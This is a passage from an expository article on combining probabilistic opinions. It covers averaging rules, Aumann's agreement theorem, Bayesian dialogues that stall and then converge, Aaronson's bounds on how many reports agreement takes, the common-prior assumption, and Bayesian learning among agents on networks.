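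Geometric averaging meets the requirement by sometimes overruling a unanimous group. When the board applies it to the four possible outcomes for the factories, each gets a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the board declines the first bet even though every member favours it. This makes some sense because the members agreed on 5/9 for opposite reasons. Each half expected a different factory to succeed, and a compromise about the factories removes both reasons. Russell and colleagues prove that weighted geometric averages are the only rules that meet their requirement, treat all possibilities alike and never change abruptly when opinions change slightly.

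### The case for averaging

Averaging has one guarantee that needs no assumptions about where the opinions came from. Hahn, Assaad and Burton (2024), in *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange*, state it for squared error, which is the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose one person gives a true claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The truth counts as 1, so their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average to 0.13. The average of their probabilities is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two probabilities.

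Since variance is never negative, the average does at least as well as a randomly chosen member does on average. The same holds for any convex measure of error, where each further step from the truth adds at least as much error as the step before. But a random member is a low standard. Ana would have done worse by moving to the midpoint than by ignoring Ben, which is consistent with the guarantee because it only compares the midpoint's error with the average of their two errors.

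A full Bayesian update does better, because it minimises the expected squared error given the reports. For the coin that favours heads or tails by 90%, with every observer seeing a separate flip, the expected squared errors are:

| Number of observers | Average of their reports | Bayesian update on their reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.0005 |

With two observers, averaging achieves most of the possible improvement, but with ten, its error is more than 70 times as large as the Bayesian one. If the coin favours heads, about 90% of observers report 0.9 and the rest report 0.1, so the average of a large group settles near 0.82. Its squared error can't fall much below 0.03, while the Bayesian update approaches certainty as more observers join.

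Hahn and colleagues studied this gap in a computer simulation. In each run, a claim was equally likely to be true or false, and there were nine possible pieces of evidence. Three would support the claim if they turned out to be true, three would count against it, and three were neutral. The agents started with one, three, five or seven pieces each. The researchers simulated 200 cases for each starting number, 800 in total.

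In one run, the agents passed pieces of evidence to their neighbours, while copies of them averaged their probabilities instead. After ten rounds, the agents who shared evidence had clustered around the pooled estimate of 0.965, but the averaging agents had a mean of 0.64. Across the 800 cases, the pooled estimate was often more extreme than any agent's initial opinion, so no average of those opinions could have reached it.

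The mean comes close to the pooled estimate when the evidence for and against a claim is roughly balanced. Hahn and colleagues expect this to be rare for matters of fact, because the truth affects what evidence there is to find. If it is raining, for example, there will be few signs that it is dry. The mean also gets closer to the pooled estimate when agents start with more of the evidence, but their opinions then differ less and averaging improves them less. Averaging is most useful when opinions differ because of random error, as readings from several equally good scales do.

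The simulation compares averaging probabilities with sharing evidence. Bayesians who heard only each other's probabilities would have had to infer the evidence behind them and might not have reached 0.965.

### When averaging agrees with Bayes' theorem

Easwaran and colleagues cite Richard Bradley, Katie Steele and Jan-Willem Romeijn among those who have pointed out that people need something simpler than Bayes' theorem, even if the theorem sets the standard. Averaging would be a good substitute if it gave the Bayesian answer under plausible conditions, and it sometimes does with a single peer.

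Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 50% and expects her peer to report either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. If she averages, she will move to 65% or 35%. This is the correct Bayesian response if the peer is overconfident, so that claims like this turn out to be true 65% of the time when he reports 80% and 35% of the time when he reports 20%. If his reports are calibrated, she should adopt them instead of averaging.

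The same rule can fail as soon as her own opinion changes. Suppose she learns something that raises her probability to 90%, while her peer will still report either 80% or 20%. Averaging would take her to 85% or 55%, so she would know before hearing the report that it would lower her probability. A Bayesian can't be in that position, because she would already have lowered her probability. Averaging is rational only if the expected value of her peer's report equals her own probability.

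Averaging is harder to justify when there is a second peer. Suppose a listener treats two people as experts, meaning that she would adopt either one's probability if she heard it alone. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, all three start at 70%. The experts then gather evidence separately, and both report 80%. The listener should move to 87%, because each expert has found independent support for the claim, but averaging would take her only to 80%.

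The conflict is general. Suppose she plans to settle on the midpoint of the experts' reports, a and b. If she hears a first, she adopts it, so she must expect the midpoint, and therefore b, to equal a on average. By the same reasoning, if she hears b first, she must expect a to equal b on average. So the average of a × b equals both the average of a² and the average of b², which makes the average of (a − b)² zero. She can therefore average the reports and still obey Bayes' theorem only if she is certain that the experts will always agree. The same holds for any weights that give both experts some influence, and Bradley took this as a reason to reject linear averaging.

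## Must ideal Bayesians who keep exchanging estimates end up agreeing?

The listener in that argument hears each expert once, and the experts never hear each other. When two agents repeatedly report and revise their estimates, each can also learn from how the other responds. If they share a prior and reason perfectly, they must eventually agree, although their estimates may appear to stop changing for a long time before they do.

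### What each agent knows

Suppose someone draws one of nine balls, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. Agent A learns only whether the number is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Agent B learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each estimates the probability that the ball is 3 or 4.

In theorists' terms, the nine possible draws are states of the world, and each agent's way of dividing them into groups, or cells, is its information partition. An agent can tell two states apart only if they are in different cells. A and B both start by giving every ball a probability of 1/9. Because they share this common prior, their estimates can differ only because they have different information. Each also knows the other's partition, but not which cell the other is in.

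The ball is number 1. A knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and gives a probability of 1/3. B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives 1/2. They disagree even though each can work out the other's estimate before anyone speaks. A can tell that B's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}. B can't tell whether A's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but A's estimate would be 1/3 either way.

The agents lack common knowledge of their estimates. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. If one student tells the whole group that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge.

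B's estimate of 1/2 is not common knowledge, because B thinks the ball could be 4. If it were 4, A would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6, and couldn't tell whether B's estimate was 1/2 or 0. So B doesn't know that A knows B's estimate. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) makes the same point with a four-state example, where two people know each other's probabilities but one gives 1/2 and the other 1/3.

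A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that a chain of this kind can reach. If the ball is 1, B can't rule out 4. If it were 4, A couldn't rule out 5. If it were 5, B couldn't rule out 7, and if it were 7, A couldn't rule out 9. Such chains reach all nine balls, so at first only the rules of the draw are common knowledge.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. He wrote that he published the result with some diffidence, because the mathematics is trivial once the terms are defined.

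Let S be the set of states that the chains can reach. S consists of whole cells of A's partition, and also of whole cells of B's. If it is common knowledge that A's probability for the event is q, then A assigns it probability q in every one of A's cells within S. The probability of the event given S is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also q. If it is common knowledge that B's probability is r, the same argument with B's cells shows that the probability given S is r. Both agents use the same prior, so q and r are equal.

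The same reasoning applies to average heights in a school. If the pupils in every class average 150 cm, so does the whole school. Sorting the same pupils by birth month can't produce groups that all average 155 cm. Because the argument is about averages, it works for estimates of any quantity, as well as for probabilities.

### From a theorem to a conversation

Aumann's theorem applies to agents whose estimates are already common knowledge. Announcing the estimates once may not make them common knowledge, because each announcement can change the listener's estimate. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that agents with a common prior and finite information partitions reach agreement just by repeatedly telling each other their current estimates.

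With the nine balls, the conversation runs as follows:

| Report | What it rules out | Balls left, judging by the reports alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, since A would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5 and 6, since B would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4, since A would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | Nothing | 1 to 3 |

Neither agent learns anything about the ball from the first two reports, since both already knew that it was no higher than 4. But the reports make this common knowledge, so B can learn from A's next report. If the ball had been 4, A would have started with 4, 5 and 6, ruled out 5 and 6 on hearing "1/2", and known that it was 4. A instead repeats "1/3", so B rules out 4 and lowers its estimate to 1/3.

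Such a conversation must end. Suppose an eavesdropper hears the reports and knows both partitions, but has no other information. Each report either shortens the eavesdropper's list of possible states or leaves it unchanged, and a finite list can get shorter only finitely many times. If A's report leaves the list unchanged, A would have reported the same number in every state on it, so that number is the event's probability given the list. If B's next report also leaves the list unchanged, B's number is that probability too. The agents then agree, and neither can learn anything more from the other's reports.

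Two agents can reach agreement without either knowing how much evidence the other has. Aumann describes two people who start with a flat prior over a coin's bias, toss the coin in private, and estimate the chance that it will land heads next time. One sees three heads in four tosses and reports 2/3, while the other sees one head in four and reports 1/3. Either report could also have come from a single toss, so each person may suspect that the other has less evidence.

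Suppose both know that each independently had an even chance of getting one toss or four. After hearing the first reports, one moves from 2/3 to 0.55 and the other from 1/3 to 0.45. Someone who had reported 2/3 after a single toss would have moved further, to 0.48. Each can therefore tell from the new reports that the other made four tosses. Together they saw four heads in eight tosses, so both move to 1/2.

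### Apparent stalls

Two agents can keep learning from each other's estimates even while neither estimate changes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

*Rational Dialogues*, a 2023 paper by the same economists, gives a worked example that is easier to follow as a lottery. Someone draws one of 3,280 tickets at random from the boxes below. A learns which row the ticket came from, B learns which column, and both want to estimate the probability that it wins.

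| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 win, 9 lose | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 win | 9 lose | | |
| Row 3 | 72 lose | 216 win | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 win | | 1 loses |
| Row 5 | | 729 lose | | 2,187 win | |

The ticket came from row 1, column 1. Three-quarters of the tickets in every row are winners, so A reports 3/4 and reveals nothing. A quarter of the tickets in column 1 are winners, so B reports 1/4. The conversation then goes on like this:

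- B's 1/4 rules out columns 4 and 5, where B would have been certain.
- A repeats 3/4. This rules out rows 4 and 5, because without columns 4 and 5 they would have left A certain.
- B repeats 1/4. This rules out columns 2 and 3, which now contain only winners and only losers respectively.
- A repeats 3/4. This rules out row 3, where only losing tickets remain.
- B now knows that the ticket came from row 1, column 1, and moves to 3/4.

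Every report after the first ruled out some possibility, though someone who heard only "3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4" could easily conclude that the agents were ignoring each other.

Agreement can also be temporary. In another of the paper's examples, the agents report 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that almost any finite sequence of probabilities, reported in turn, could come from two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only restriction is that if one agent reports 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree. The proof works backwards from the final agreement. At each step, it adds possibilities that lead the earlier speaker to report the required number, and the next report then rules those possibilities out. In the lottery, for example, the 72 losing tickets bring B's probability in column 1 down from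 3/4 to 1/4.

A transcript alone therefore can't show that two people have stopped learning from each other, or that they are irrational. But these examples depend on exact coincidences. If the proportion of winners differed slightly from row to row, A's first report would identify the row. According to the 1982 paper, examples in which the agents fail to reach the pooled estimate are rare, and with probability 1 the agents reach it in one step. Long stalls should be similarly rare between agents who report exact probabilities. People who round their estimates create many more ties, since "about 75%" can stand for several different bodies of evidence.

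### Quantities with infinitely many possible values

The eavesdropper's list has to be finite, but a quantity such as the weight of a crate can take infinitely many values. Nielsen extended the result to such cases in 1984. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) gives a proof using martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value always equals the current one.

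An ideal Bayesian's estimates form a martingale. If A expected to raise an estimate after the next report, A would already have raised it. A never forgets anything, so each new estimate is based on at least as much information as the last. If the quantity has a finite variance, A's estimates must converge to a limit, a, and B's to a limit, b.

Each agent hears all of the other's reports, so in the long run both agents know a and b. Let x be the quantity they are estimating. Among cases in which A has the same information, b is a fixed number and the average of x is a. The average of x × b over all cases is therefore the average of a × b. B's estimate of x is b, so by the same reasoning the average of x × b is also the average of b². So a × b and b² have the same average, and swapping the agents shows that a² has that average too. As in the argument about the listener who defers to two experts,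 the average of (a − b)² must then be zero, so a and b are equal with probability 1.

The proof guarantees agreement only in the limit, so the estimates may keep getting closer without ever being equal. If the agents send less informative messages, they may not agree even after infinitely many rounds. In an example from *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022), Ann and Bob know that a number is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4. They would find the answer immediately if they shared what they know, but they may only say whether they know the number. Everyone says "I don't know" in every round. Each round rules out some numbers, but Carol can deduce that the answer is 4 only after one infinite sequence of rounds followed by another.

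No real conversation could go on that long, and Crescenzi doesn't claim that the model is practical. The paper also shows that agents can reach agreement by exchanging something other than probabilities, such as decisions, as long as any two agents with the same information would make the same decision. They must also obey the sure-thing principle, which means that if they would make the same decision in each of several separate cases, they also make it without knowing which case holds. Everyone must be able to reach everyone else, directly or through others, and anyone who receives a message must reply.

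### How many reports it takes

Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that ideal Bayesians who keep exchanging estimates reach approximate agreement fairly quickly. He had at first suspected that honest, rational people disagree because such a conversation, though certain to end, could take too long to be useful.

Suppose the quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the agents want their estimates to be within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If they take turns reporting their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) reports:

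| Largest acceptable gap (ε) | Acceptable chance of a larger gap (δ) | Reports needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The limit on how many reports the agents need doesn't depend on how much they know, so it is the same for two people who each have a lifetime of evidence as for two people with a page of notes.

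The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, which rises as they become better informed. When B hears A's report and updates, the average square of B's new estimate exceeds that of A's estimate by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so a gap this large can occur with that probability at most 1/(δε²) times.

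Instead of exact numbers, the agents can report whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what someone who had heard only the conversation would estimate. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), with a factor of about 3,000 in Aaronson's proof. For N agents in a network, the number of messages grows at most in proportion to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another.

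Some conversations take almost 1/ε² reports. In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob each hold a list of random plus or minus signs, and the quantity they are estimating depends on products of one sign from each list. Whenever Alice reveals a sign, she settles one disagreement but gives Bob the information that creates another just as large. They could avoid this long exchange by sending two short messages that reveal the signs with gradually increasing noise.

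These guarantees depend on the agents' prior. Aaronson explains that both agents start the conversation expecting to agree, but they may not if their prior is badly wrong about the world. Computing the estimates is also much harder than exchanging them. Aaronson gives a method by which agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that quantity is a billion when the tolerances δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson's conclusion that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement is convincing for the number of messages, but much less so for the computation.

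### When knowledge is only nearly common

Even a small doubt about whether a message arrived can prevent full common knowledge. Pawlowitsch and colleagues measure how far agents can fall short of it and still nearly agree.

Their measure has two parts for any set of states. One is how well each agent can tell whether the true state is in the set. Let a be the larger of the two agents' errors, as a share of the set's probability. The other part, b, is the share of the set in which the agents' estimates are not the ones in question. If 3a + 2b is at most 1, the two estimates can differ by no more than

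(2a + b) ÷ (1 + a)

When a and b are both zero, this is Aumann's theorem. When both are 0.01, the estimates can differ by at most about 0.03.

In the nine-ball example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives a useful limit on how far apart the two estimates can be before anyone speaks. B can recognise this set exactly. A's closest match is {1, 2, 3}, which misses one ball in four, so a is 1/4. Each agent's estimate is the same for all four balls, 1/3 for A and 1/2 for B, so b is zero. The formula allows a difference of up to 0.4, and the actual difference is 1/6.

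Pawlowitsch and colleagues also adapt the martingale argument to agents who never learn each other's estimates exactly. If the remaining uncertainty about each estimate has an expected variance of at most v, and the quantity has a prior variance of V, the average squared difference between the limits of their estimates is at most 2√(vV). For an event with a prior probability of 1/2, V is 0.25, so uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.01 allows a typical difference of up to 0.1. This is only an upper bound, but the guarantee weakens quickly when reports are imprecise.

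### The common prior

These results depend mainly on the common prior. Suppose one agent's prior probability of rain is 0.3, another's is 0.6, and neither has any evidence. They can announce these numbers, making them common knowledge, and still disagree, because neither learns anything from the other's report. Aumann's proof fails here because the two agents give the event different probabilities over the same set of states. Feinberg (1995), in *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem*, found that agents without a common prior can have common knowledge of a disagreement in various cases, though not all.

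Even agents with a common prior can end up disagreeing if they learn something they thought was impossible. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives an example with four possible states, a, b, c and d. Alice and Bob both start out certain that the state is d, but it is actually b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. Each is certain of what the other thinks, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end, yet they still disagree. Bayes' theorem doesn't rule this out because it doesn't determine how to update on an event with zero prior probability.

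Yang and Brandenburger restore agreement without assuming a full common prior. The agents need to have the same probabilities only conditional on the smallest event that contains the true state and that both agents could learn. Each agent must also be certain of their own probabilities, and anything they are certain of must count as part of their information.

In ordinary cases this relaxes the assumption only a little. Aumann's proof already uses the prior only within the set S, so the agents can disagree about states outside S, but they still have to start from the same probabilities within it.

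*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, a 2015 philosophy paper, criticises Aumann's theorem for relying on assumptions that his statement of it leaves out. The agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share and that they both update on it by conditioning. If B suspects that A started from a different prior, B may attribute a surprising report to that prior and learn little from it. The proof also assumes common knowledge that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Geanakoplos showed that agreement can survive some errors in how agents process information, provided that they never rule out the true state and that the errors meet a further condition called balance.

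Aumann himself had doubts about the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against this, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

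Aaronson uses a result of Hanson's to show how human arguments differ from this model. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice hears this and says 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas few people in an argument expect to move an opponent that far. Alice already took into account what she learned from Bob's estimate when she said 90%, so she has no reason to expect his reply to be lower.

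The obvious explanation for lasting disagreement is that people have different priors, but Aaronson asks where those differences come from. If two people differ because they had different teachers or friends, they had the same prior before meeting them and have since updated on different experiences. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson follow this reasoning back to differences in DNA at conception. Even if the difference is genetic, Aaronson asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion they would have reversed if born with different genes.

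## When Bayesians agree, have they found the best estimate?

Bayesians with a common prior who keep exchanging estimates must eventually agree, but they may agree without learning anything. Suppose Eve and Finn each roll a fair die in private and want to know the probability that the two rolls match. Whatever Eve rolled, Finn's die had a one in six chance of showing the same number, so her estimate is 1/6, and so is his. Each could have predicted the other's estimate before anyone rolled, so the estimates are common knowledge from the start, and exchanging them gives neither person new information. But if Eve tells Finn that she rolled a four, he knows whether the rolls match.

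Eve's roll is useless on its own but decisive when combined with Finn's. Sharing estimates can't reveal her roll, because every roll leads to the same estimate.

### How rare are such cases?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like this rare because they depend on exact ties. Suppose the dice are slightly unfair, and both people know that the chances of rolling one to six are 16.2%, 16.4%, 16.6%, 16.8%, 16.9% and 17.1%. If Eve rolls a six, she reports 17.1%. No other roll would have led to that report, so Finn can tell what she rolled and replies with 0 or 1. If someone picked the six chances at random from a continuous range, the probability that any two were equal would be zero.

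Breaking the tie this way requires exact reports. If Eve and Finn round to whole percentages, they report "16%" after rolling a one or a two and "17%" after any higher roll. Suppose Eve rolls a six and Finn a five. From her "17%", he learns that she rolled at least a three, so his estimate rises to 16.9 ÷ 67.4, or about 25%. From his "25%", she learns the same about his roll, and her estimate also rises to about 25%. Every pair of rolls from three to six would have produced these reports, so their estimates stay at about 25%, although the pooled estimate is 0.

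People also create exact ties on purpose, as they do with fair dice. In cryptography, secret sharing splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough people combine them. To hide a 0 or a 1 among four people, a dealer picks a random whole number from 0 to 4 and multiplies it by 1 for the first person, by 2 for the second, and so on. The dealer then adds the secret to each result, divides by 5, and gives each person the remainder. Each remainder is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, whether the secret is 0 or 1, but any two people can work out the secret together. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) uses this method to construct a case where all the experts report the same probability, although their combined information reveals the truth.

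### Independent evidence about a yes-or-no claim

Agreement does guarantee the pooled estimate when the agents' evidence is conditionally independent. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) proved this for true-or-false claims in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*. Their condition is that one agent's signal carries no information about another's once you know whether the claim is true. Separate flips of a biased coin meet this condition for the claim that the coin favours heads. The dice example fails it because someone who knew that the rolls matched could infer Finn's roll from Eve's.

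Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, give a short proof. With independent signals and a prior of 1/2, each signal adds an amount to the log odds, and the total determines the pooled estimate. In every case where the agents agree on 0.7, Eve's estimate is 0.7, so the pooled estimate must average 0.7 across these cases whatever her signal contributed. Her contribution is therefore uncorrelated with the pooled estimate. The same is true of every other agent's contribution, so the total is also uncorrelated with the pooled estimate. But the pooled estimate always rises with the total, so neither can vary across these cases, and the pooled estimate must be exactly 0.7.

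It doesn't matter how the agents reached agreement. As their number grows, the probability that they favour the wrong answer falls exponentially.

The guarantee fails if the agents might have overlapping evidence. For example, suppose two people each see the 90% or 10% coin land heads, with an even chance that they watched the same flip. They settle on a 94.0% probability that it is the 90% coin, which is too high if they saw the same flip and too low if they saw different ones. Either could resolve this by saying which flip they saw, but they can't convey that by sharing only their probabilities.

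A weaker condition is that the signals are uncorrelated given the truth. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz show that, under this condition, the chance that n agents agree on the wrong answer is no more than 4d/(n + d), where d measures how noisy each signal is. They may still miss the pooled estimate. In one of their examples, applied here to 100 agents, 75 receive one hint and 25 receive the opposite hint. The majority hint is right 99.2% of the time. Each agent also holds a random bit, and the sum of all the bits is odd if the claim is true and even if it is false. If the agents reveal only their hints, they agree and are right 99.2% of the time, although sharing their bits too would make them certain.

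Agreement on which answer is more likely guarantees less than agreement on a probability. Mossel and Tamuz describe a senate of 100 members, each with a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The senators pool their signals and announce only the answer they consider more likely. Everyone else has one such signal, but the senate's announcement outweighs it, so the whole population agrees. If the senate had only five members, the agreed answer would be wrong 21% of the time, however many other people had evidence. If some people could have arbitrarily strong evidence, agreement on a wrong answer would not last in a large population, because someone would have good reason to reject it.

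### Evidence with diminishing value

Frongillo and colleagues use a different condition, which applies to estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth no more to someone who has the other than to someone who doesn't. A signal's worth is the amount by which it reduces the expected squared error:

| Two signals | Worth of one alone | Worth to someone who has the other |
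|---|---|---|
| Separate flips of the 90% or 10% coin | 0.160 | 0.035 |
| The same flip of that coin | 0.160 | 0 |
| Rolls of two fair dice | 0 | 0.139 |

The signals must remain substitutes after any partial information about them is revealed. Suppose Eve and Finn read the same reliable weather forecast, which is equally likely to give a 10% or a 90% chance of rain. Each also holds a random bit, and it will rain if the bits differ. One person's information reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, and adding the other's reduces it to 0. The second reduction is smaller, so the signals are substitutes at the start. But if the forecast is 90%, both say 90% and learn nothing more. Once the forecast is public, the signals are no longer substitutes, because either bit alone leaves the error at 0.09 while both together reduce it to 0.

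If the condition holds throughout, near agreement implies near accuracy. Let ε be a quarter of the average squared gap between the two final estimates, which is their average squared distance from their midpoint. Frongillo and colleagues prove that each estimate's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is then at most

10 × ε^(1/3)

When ε is zero, both agents hold the pooled estimate, but the guarantee weakens very quickly as ε grows. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the typical gap between the agents must be at most about 0.00006. Above a typical gap of about 0.008, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the average squared distance can never exceed 0.25 anyway. The theorem's limit on the average squared distance is for the worst case, so agents may do much better. If the signals fall short of being substitutes by an amount δ, the limit rises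 by δ.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands. If the agents nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same band, so Finn would learn little from hearing which band Eve's estimate is in. An outsider who has heard only the conversation and the band would learn little from the rest of Eve's evidence, because he already knows her estimate to within the width of the band. Since the signals are substitutes, Finn, who also has evidence of his own, would learn no more from it than the outsider would. Finn therefore has little left to learn from Eve's evidence as a whole.

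So agents with substitutable signals who come close to agreement stay fairly close. This condition rules out the sudden reversals in *Rational Dialogues*, where agents repeat the same number and then both move to another.

Squared distance is a poor measure of agreement about very unlikely events. If Eve gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 billion and Finn gives it 1 in 100, the squared distance between their estimates is only 0.0001. Frongillo and colleagues extend their result to other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which these two probabilities are far apart.

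### Normal measurements on a network

Agents with normally distributed measurements can reach the pooled estimate even if many of them never talk to each other. Mossel and colleagues study networks where all measurements are independent and equally precise, and where the agents remember every report and know the whole network.

For the three agents in a line, who measured 0, 3 and 9 and all report at the same time, the estimates are:

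| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After one round | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round, A and C each hear 3 from B, while B hears 0 from A and 9 from C. In the second round, A hears B's new estimate of 4. A knows that B has heard from both ends of the line, so 4 must be the average of all three measurements, including A's own. A therefore adopts 4 and gives no further weight to its own estimate of 1.5. C does the same.

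The covariance formula for two estimates gives the same answer. If each measurement has a variance of 1, A's estimate of 1.5 has a variance of 1/2 and B's estimate of 4 has a variance of 1/3. Their covariance is also 1/3, because B's estimate uses all of A's measurements. The weight on A's estimate is proportional to B's variance minus the covariance, so it is zero.

B hears 1.5 and 6 in the second round. Each is the average of two measurements, and both include B's own 3. B can multiply each report by 2 to recover the sums, then subtract the 3 that it would otherwise count twice:

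(2 × 1.5 + 2 × 6 − 3) ÷ 3 = 4

B gains nothing from this calculation, having already heard 0 and 9 directly. In a longer line, the same subtraction extracts new evidence. Suppose a fourth agent, who measured 8, talks only to C. After one round, C's estimate is the average of 3, 9 and 8, or 6.67. In the second round, B combines it with A's 1.5:

(2 × 1.5 + 3 × 6.67 − 3) ÷ 4 = 5

This is the average of all four measurements. A hears it from B and adopts it one round later.

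On any tree (a network without loops), every agent can subtract the overlap in this way. All of them reach the simple average in D rounds, where D is the number of steps between the two agents who are furthest apart (the network's diameter). No method could be faster, since evidence travels only one step per round.

In a network with loops, the same measurement can reach an agent by several routes. An agent who knows the network can still correct for this overlap, because every estimate is a weighted average of the original measurements. The agent can calculate the weights in those averages without knowing the measurements, and use them to find the covariance between any two reports. These covariances determine the best weight to give each report.

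Mossel and colleagues prove that N agents on any connected network stop updating after at most 2N·D rounds. An agent's estimate changes only when a report contains information the agent couldn't already calculate from earlier reports. This can happen to each agent at most N times, because there are only N measurements. If any one agent's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, every agent has finished updating, because a neighbour with a better estimate would have passed it on, as would that neighbour's neighbours, and so on across the network.

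The shared estimate must be the simple average of the N measurements. An agent always has its own measurement, and its best estimate gives that measurement a weight of at least 1/N, even if the rest of its information is the average of all the others. Since everyone ends with the same estimate, that estimate gives every measurement a weight of at least 1/N, and because the weights add up to one, each must be exactly 1/N.

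The limit of 2N·D can be far higher than the number of rounds needed. For the three-agent line it is 12 rounds, but the agents need only two. In simulations where every agent had the same number of neighbours, d, the process took about N/d rounds. For 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each and a diameter of 5, that would be 100 rounds, compared with a limit of 10,000. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to N.

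Agents can reach the pooled estimate without learning everyone's measurement. In a star with one agent at the centre and three around it, each outer agent learns the centre's measurement but only the average of the other two outer agents' measurements.

### What the agents must know and calculate

This works only if the agents know where the reports come from. If A didn't know that B talks to C, A couldn't tell which measurements went into B's 4. The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, who had studied almost the same model, considered it unrealistic to assume that everyone knows the network. Mossel and colleagues reply that the agents need only the covariances between their neighbours' estimates, which they might learn in some other way. That requires less knowledge, but people rarely know how much their friends' opinions rely on the same information.

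When measurements are normally distributed, the calculation is manageable because an agent keeps track of a table of weights no larger than N by N. With other kinds of evidence, an agent may have to consider every combination of signals that could have produced the reports so far. If 50 agents each start with one private bit, there are about a million billion combinations.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that the agents' calculation is NP-hard, which means that no fast method works in every case unless many problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard turn out to be easy. This is true even if the agents' signals are independent given the truth and they report their full probabilities, so agents who are sure to reach the pooled estimate in theory may be unable to calculate it.

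For agents who report only the likelier of two answers, the proof uses a known hard problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The problem is to tell whether a set of 85% of the points can touch every line, or whether doing so takes at least 99.9% of them. Hazła and colleagues turn each graph into a network of agents. By the third round of reports, one agent should be almost certain of one answer in the first case and of the opposite answer in the second. An approximate calculation wouldn't help, because the agent must still tell whether a claim is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.

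The proof concerns the worst case, and Hazła and colleagues don't argue that such networks are common. They also give an efficient method for networks in which every agent directly observes everyone its neighbours observe.

### Weaker conditions for accuracy

Agents can sometimes reach the pooled estimate even if their signals aren't substitutes. Suppose Eve and Finn both know that crates of one type weigh 100 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Eve weighs one of these crates on a scale whose error has the same standard deviation. The scale shows 120 kg, so she estimates 110 kg. Finn knows that the scale reads exactly 14 kg too high, but he can't see the reading, so his estimate stays at 100 kg. Knowing the error doesn't help him estimate the weight until he combines it with Eve's reading, which shows that the crate weighs 106 kg.

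Eve and Finn can reach the best estimate by talking to each other. When Eve says "110", Finn infers that the scale shows 120, subtracts 14 and replies "106". But if each of them sent a single estimate to a third person, that person would have only 110 and 100, and couldn't work out the answer.

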